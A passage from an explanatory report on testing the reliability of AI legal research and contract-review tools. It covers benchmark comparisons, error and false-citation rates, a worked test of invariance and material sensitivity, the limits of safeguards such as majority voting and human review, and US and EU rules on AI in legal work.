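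Das and colleagues also conclude that experts' questions generally lead to fewer errors than citizens' questions, but their results are mixed. On Luxembourg's civil code, Llama 3 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 80.0 percent of answers to citizens' questions and 26.2 percent of answers to experts' questions. With GPT-5 and the same search method, the rates were 2.9 percent for citizens' questions and 11.7 percent for experts'. Their example of a citizen's question, which asks the minimum age at which a child can consent to data processing, is short and clear, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the systems would handle a confused account of a dispute.

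Judges need high invariance and stability, because the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on which police officer wrote the report or how many times the clerk ran the model. They need material sensitivity just as much, because cases that differ in legally relevant ways should be treated differently. A consistent error is particularly harmful in a court that gives every judge the same tool. Errors can matter even in sorting new cases, and Hu and colleagues' survey of legal applications warns that misclassifying a case at filing could send it into the wrong procedure and affect the parties' rights. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60 percent reported using at least one AI tool and 30 percent reported using AI for legal research.

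### Commercial research tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 US research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. When the legal products gave an answer, their average accuracy was 78 to 81 percent, about the same as ChatGPT's 80 percent. The legal products cited better sources, scoring six points higher than ChatGPT on that measure. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's didn't fall.

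Drozdov and colleagues' more recent test produced much lower scores than Vals AI's, but it gives no credit for partly correct answers and Vals AI does, so the lower scores don't mean that the tools have become worse. Coverage also differed. One product, Midpage, had technical failures on three questions and couldn't find the right documents for eight. ChatGPT also failed to find the documents for eight questions but still answered from memory, which earned it some points, though a careful lawyer would be wary of such answers.

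Vals AI's overall score weights accuracy at 50 percent, source quality at 40 percent and presentation at 10 percent. The products scored 74 to 78 percent overall and the lawyers scored 69 percent. However, the lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out elements of the reference answer.

The published results may also be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then withdrew, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). None of the market leaders appears in the results (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

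Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which Williams cites, found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries. This finding is a reason to test such tools, but older error rates like these aren't estimates of how current versions perform.

Even a recent benchmark can fail to show which system will do best on a firm's own questions. In Das and colleagues' benchmark on the civil code, keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest error rate of the eight systems, with unsupported claims in 8.3 percent of answers. On the expert's new questions about the same code, that rate was 33.8 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the same search system with GPT-4. A firm that relied on the benchmark to choose between them would have picked the worse of the two by this measure.

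### A test on a firm's own matters

A firm or court could test a tool as follows:

1. Choose one task, such as finding restrictions on transferring a contract, and draw a random sample of recent matters. Run the test only where the firm's confidentiality duties allow it to process client documents.
2. Have a lawyer record the correct answer for each matter, then write one label-preserving and one label-changing version. Have a second lawyer answer all three versions independently, and drop any matter on which the two still disagree after discussion.
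3. Submit every version five times, each in a new session. Record the date, the tool's version, its settings, the prompt and any documents supplied.
4. Report coverage, clean accuracy, invariance and material sensitivity separately, and use the repeated calls to measure stability. Set a minimum for each before looking at the results.
5. Repeat the test after every update to the model, search system or prompt, and revise the answers when the law changes. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its name doesn't, so a firm should also retest on a fixed schedule.

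For 200 matters, the test needs 3,000 model calls, which are cheap, and 400 edited documents. If a lawyer takes half an hour to write and check each edit, the documents take 200 hours, which large firms can afford but most legal aid clinics can't. Williams argues that clinics and trial judges shouldn't have to measure reliability themselves, and proposes shared benchmarks and test software that organisations can run on private data.

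Errors on questions about the same contract may be related, so sampling one question from each contract makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, accounts for related errors by resampling whole contracts. An older model returned text for 1,335 of 2,938 questions that had no relevant clause, a false-positive rate of 45.4 percent with an interval of 43.3 to 47.9. Treating every question as independent would give 43.6 to 47.2, which is slightly too narrow. Rare clauses need a larger sample. Even with 102 contracts, only nine of 41 kinds of clause appeared in at least 30 contracts and were absent from at least 30.

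### A worked example

Suppose a firm tests a tool on 200 supply contracts by asking whether the supplier needs the customer's consent to transfer the contract. One contract says the supplier may not assign it without the customer's prior written consent. The label-preserving version says any assignment by the supplier requires the customer's written approval in advance. The label-changing version lets the supplier assign the contract after giving written notice.

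The firm runs the test before and after an update. The table uses the first of the five calls and counts a missing answer as neither correct nor matching any other answer. A pair counts towards material sensitivity only if the tool answers both the original and the label-changing version correctly.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 190 of 200 (95%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
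| Clean accuracy | 170 of 200 (85%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Invariance | 164 of 200 (82%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Material sensitivity | 160 of 200 (80%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Average of the four | 85.5% | 86.5% |

The average rises by a point, but the new version fails on 70 of the 200 changed clauses, up from 40. Changed clauses are the main reason for reading contracts, yet a firm that saw only the average would install the update.

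The firm also needs to know whether the loss could be due to chance. Suppose the old version passed and the new one failed on *b* pairs, and the reverse happened on *c* pairs. With *n* pairs in total, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

If *b* is 38 and *c* is 8, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The loss in material sensitivity is 15 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 21, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The change in clean accuracy is less certain. If the new version corrected ten old errors and made six new ones, accuracy rose by two points, with an interval from a loss of two to a gain of six.

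Before deciding, the firm should separate the 70 failures into those where the model missed a new consent requirement and those where it missed the removal of one. The first kind could lead a client to transfer a contract unlawfully, while the second might only lead to an unnecessary letter. The firm should also use the repeated calls to separate the effect of the new wording from variation between runs of the same prompt.

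### What each safeguard catches

Firms can reduce some of these errors without changing the model, but every common safeguard has a blind spot.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated asking | Answers that vary from call to call | Errors that recur on every call |
| Majority voting | Occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right | Recurring errors, and how close the vote was |
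| Withholding answers | Errors made with low confidence | Confident errors |
| Source checking | Invented cases, misquotations and many misstatements | Authorities that the answer never mentions |
| Human review | Errors that a reviewer can see in the answer | Omissions, and what another call would have produced |

Taking a majority vote across repeated calls to a model can make a wrong answer look dependable. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 15, and answers the remaining 15 correctly on 70 percent of calls. One call per question would get 80.5 questions right on average. A vote among five calls would get 82.6 right, because the vote would be correct 84 percent of the time on the questions where the answers vary. But the vote would be unanimously wrong on the 15 questions the model always misses, and only about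 83 percent of all unanimous answers would be right.

The tool should therefore show how the votes split as well as the winning answer, so that a lawyer can spend more time on the close votes. Rewording the question between calls would also reveal errors that depend on wording. Using several models can catch errors that only one of them makes, but as the split appeals showed, models can agree with each other far more often than with the court.

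A tool that withholds an answer has to make that clear. In Liu and colleagues' contract test, "no related clause" could mean that the contract had no such clause or that the model had missed it. A screening tool needs a separate "unsure" answer, and a lawyer needs to read every contract that receives it. Better reasoning may not make models better at abstaining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a study in which training models to reason worsened their ability to abstain by an average of 24 percent.

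Checking sources is still necessary, because newer models don't always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The best versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024 produced false citations 1.23 percent of the time, compared with 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, which leaves more to check.

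They then tested whether models could find errors planted in legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent with search tools found 84.4 percent of them, but its F1 of 55.0 percent implies that about 59 of every 100 warnings were false. Half of the brief excerpts contained an error, so false warnings would probably make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary work. The agent found only 52.8 percent of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers. A firm with a commercial database could supply them.

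A real citation can also fail to support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that checkers should ask whether the authority supports the claim for the relevant court, place and date. Models can do part of this when they have the full text. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 3,396 claims about New York appeal decisions, and the best reached 97 percent accuracy. The models detected contradictions more easily than a lack of support, and plausible invented citations caused the largest drop in accuracy. The claims were machine-written, so errors in real briefs may be harder or easier to detect.

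Most rules rely on human review as a safeguard, but reviewers have trouble catching omissions. Williams points out that a memo gives no sign of a controlling case it left out, and that a reviewer can find the case only by repeating the research. Software that flags possible gaps may help. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that shows reviewers omitted facts and unsupported claims.

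Reviewers also usually see only one answer, and the opposite answer may read just as well, as it did on the split appeals. A written policy doesn't guarantee proper review either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams describes, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though his or her firm's policy required independent verification.

### Duties of lawyers and courts

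US lawyers have a duty of competence, which the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies to generative AI. As Williams summarises it, a lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less when prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The firm in the worked example might therefore justify lighter checks for some tasks, but its own test results would make that hard for contracts with unusual transfer clauses.

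New York's court system adopted a policy on AI in court filings (22 NYCRR Part 161) in March 2026, effective 1 June. It permits AI and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The rule also applies to people without lawyers, although they may have no access to a commercial database. Because the rule forbids any fabricated authority, an AI tool's low average error rate does not excuse a filing that contains one.

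A separate interim policy for New York's judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. Judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Williams notes that when the court system approves a tool, it confirms that the technology is safe to use, not that the tool suits a particular legal task. None of these New York rules sets a minimum for accuracy, invariance or material sensitivity, so a judge who wants to know whether a tool treats like cases alike still has to find or produce the evidence.

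### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The article sets no minimum scores, but it lists accuracy and robustness as separate requirements, so a provider would have trouble defending a low score on one with a high score on the other. The requirement for consistent performance is also a reason to retest systems after updates.

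Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. For courts, it covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't cover purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, and the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. Sorting new cases is harder to classify, because it may be clerical or may determine which procedure a party receives.

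Whether a tool is high-risk depends more on its intended use than on the underlying model. A research tool sold to help judges apply the law would normally be high-risk, but the same model sold to a law firm for contract screening wouldn't be high-risk under this heading. A chatbot that explains tenancy law to the public wouldn't be either, even though its users may be the least able to notice a mistake.

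These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for some systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A court buying a tool before December 2027 should therefore ask whether the provider will meet Article 15 anyway and write the answer into the contract.
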